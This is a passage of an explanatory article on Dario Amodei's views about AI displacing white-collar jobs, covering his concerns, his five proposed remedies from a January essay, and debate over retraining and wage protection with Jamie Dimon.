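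Amodei is concerned about the speed of the change, but he accepts that speed alone would only make the transition more painful. His stronger concern is that AI is learning a wide range of mental skills at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so somebody who loses one of them could normally move to another. If AI learns to do all three at once, and is also good at whatever new jobs appear, it is much harder to say what other work that person could do. He also worries that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, as it did when it went from a mediocre coder to a very strong one. The people it overtakes first may be those who find it hardest to retrain.

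At the May event, Amodei sounded more hopeful. His argument that people can concentrate on the 10 per cent of the work that AI leaves them now covered jobs in general. Lichtenberg presents this as a change of story and wonders whether political pressure explains it. The change is smaller than it looks, because Amodei's January essay had already described the same effect as a stage that comes before machines do everything. He also repeated his warning in May, saying AI's speed could strain the system and cause a "big disruption".

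Amodei's January essay proposes five remedies. The first is better data on which jobs AI is displacing, including the figures Anthropic publishes on how people use its models. This would help a government decide what to do, but it wouldn't give displaced workers an income. The second is for AI companies to steer customers towards doing more work with the same staff instead of the same work with fewer people. Amodei admits that the market will produce both and that any competitive AI company will have to serve both, which limits how much Anthropic can do.

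Amodei also wants employers to move people to new roles before laying them off and, in a much richer world, perhaps to keep paying them after they stop adding economic value. Anthropic might be able to afford that, but a struggling company that has just replaced its programmers to save money is unlikely to do it. His fourth remedy is philanthropy, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The fifth is progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. He thinks private action won't be enough for a problem this large.

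In May Amodei also backed government-funded retraining and some form of wage protection, as did Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Retraining fits poorly with Amodei's own argument, because if AI will soon be good at the new jobs too, a programmer who becomes a financial analyst may gain only a year or two. Retraining makes more sense if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep a large share of the deciding and delivering.

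Taxes and direct payments would help in either case, but only if they arrive in time and reach the people who need them. Dimon's model was the US aid programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. He conceded that it had failed after the North American trade agreement of the 1990s because the benefits were too hard to get. Amodei sees all five of his January remedies as ways to buy time. He expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, and hopes that by then it can help people work out how to reorganise the economy.
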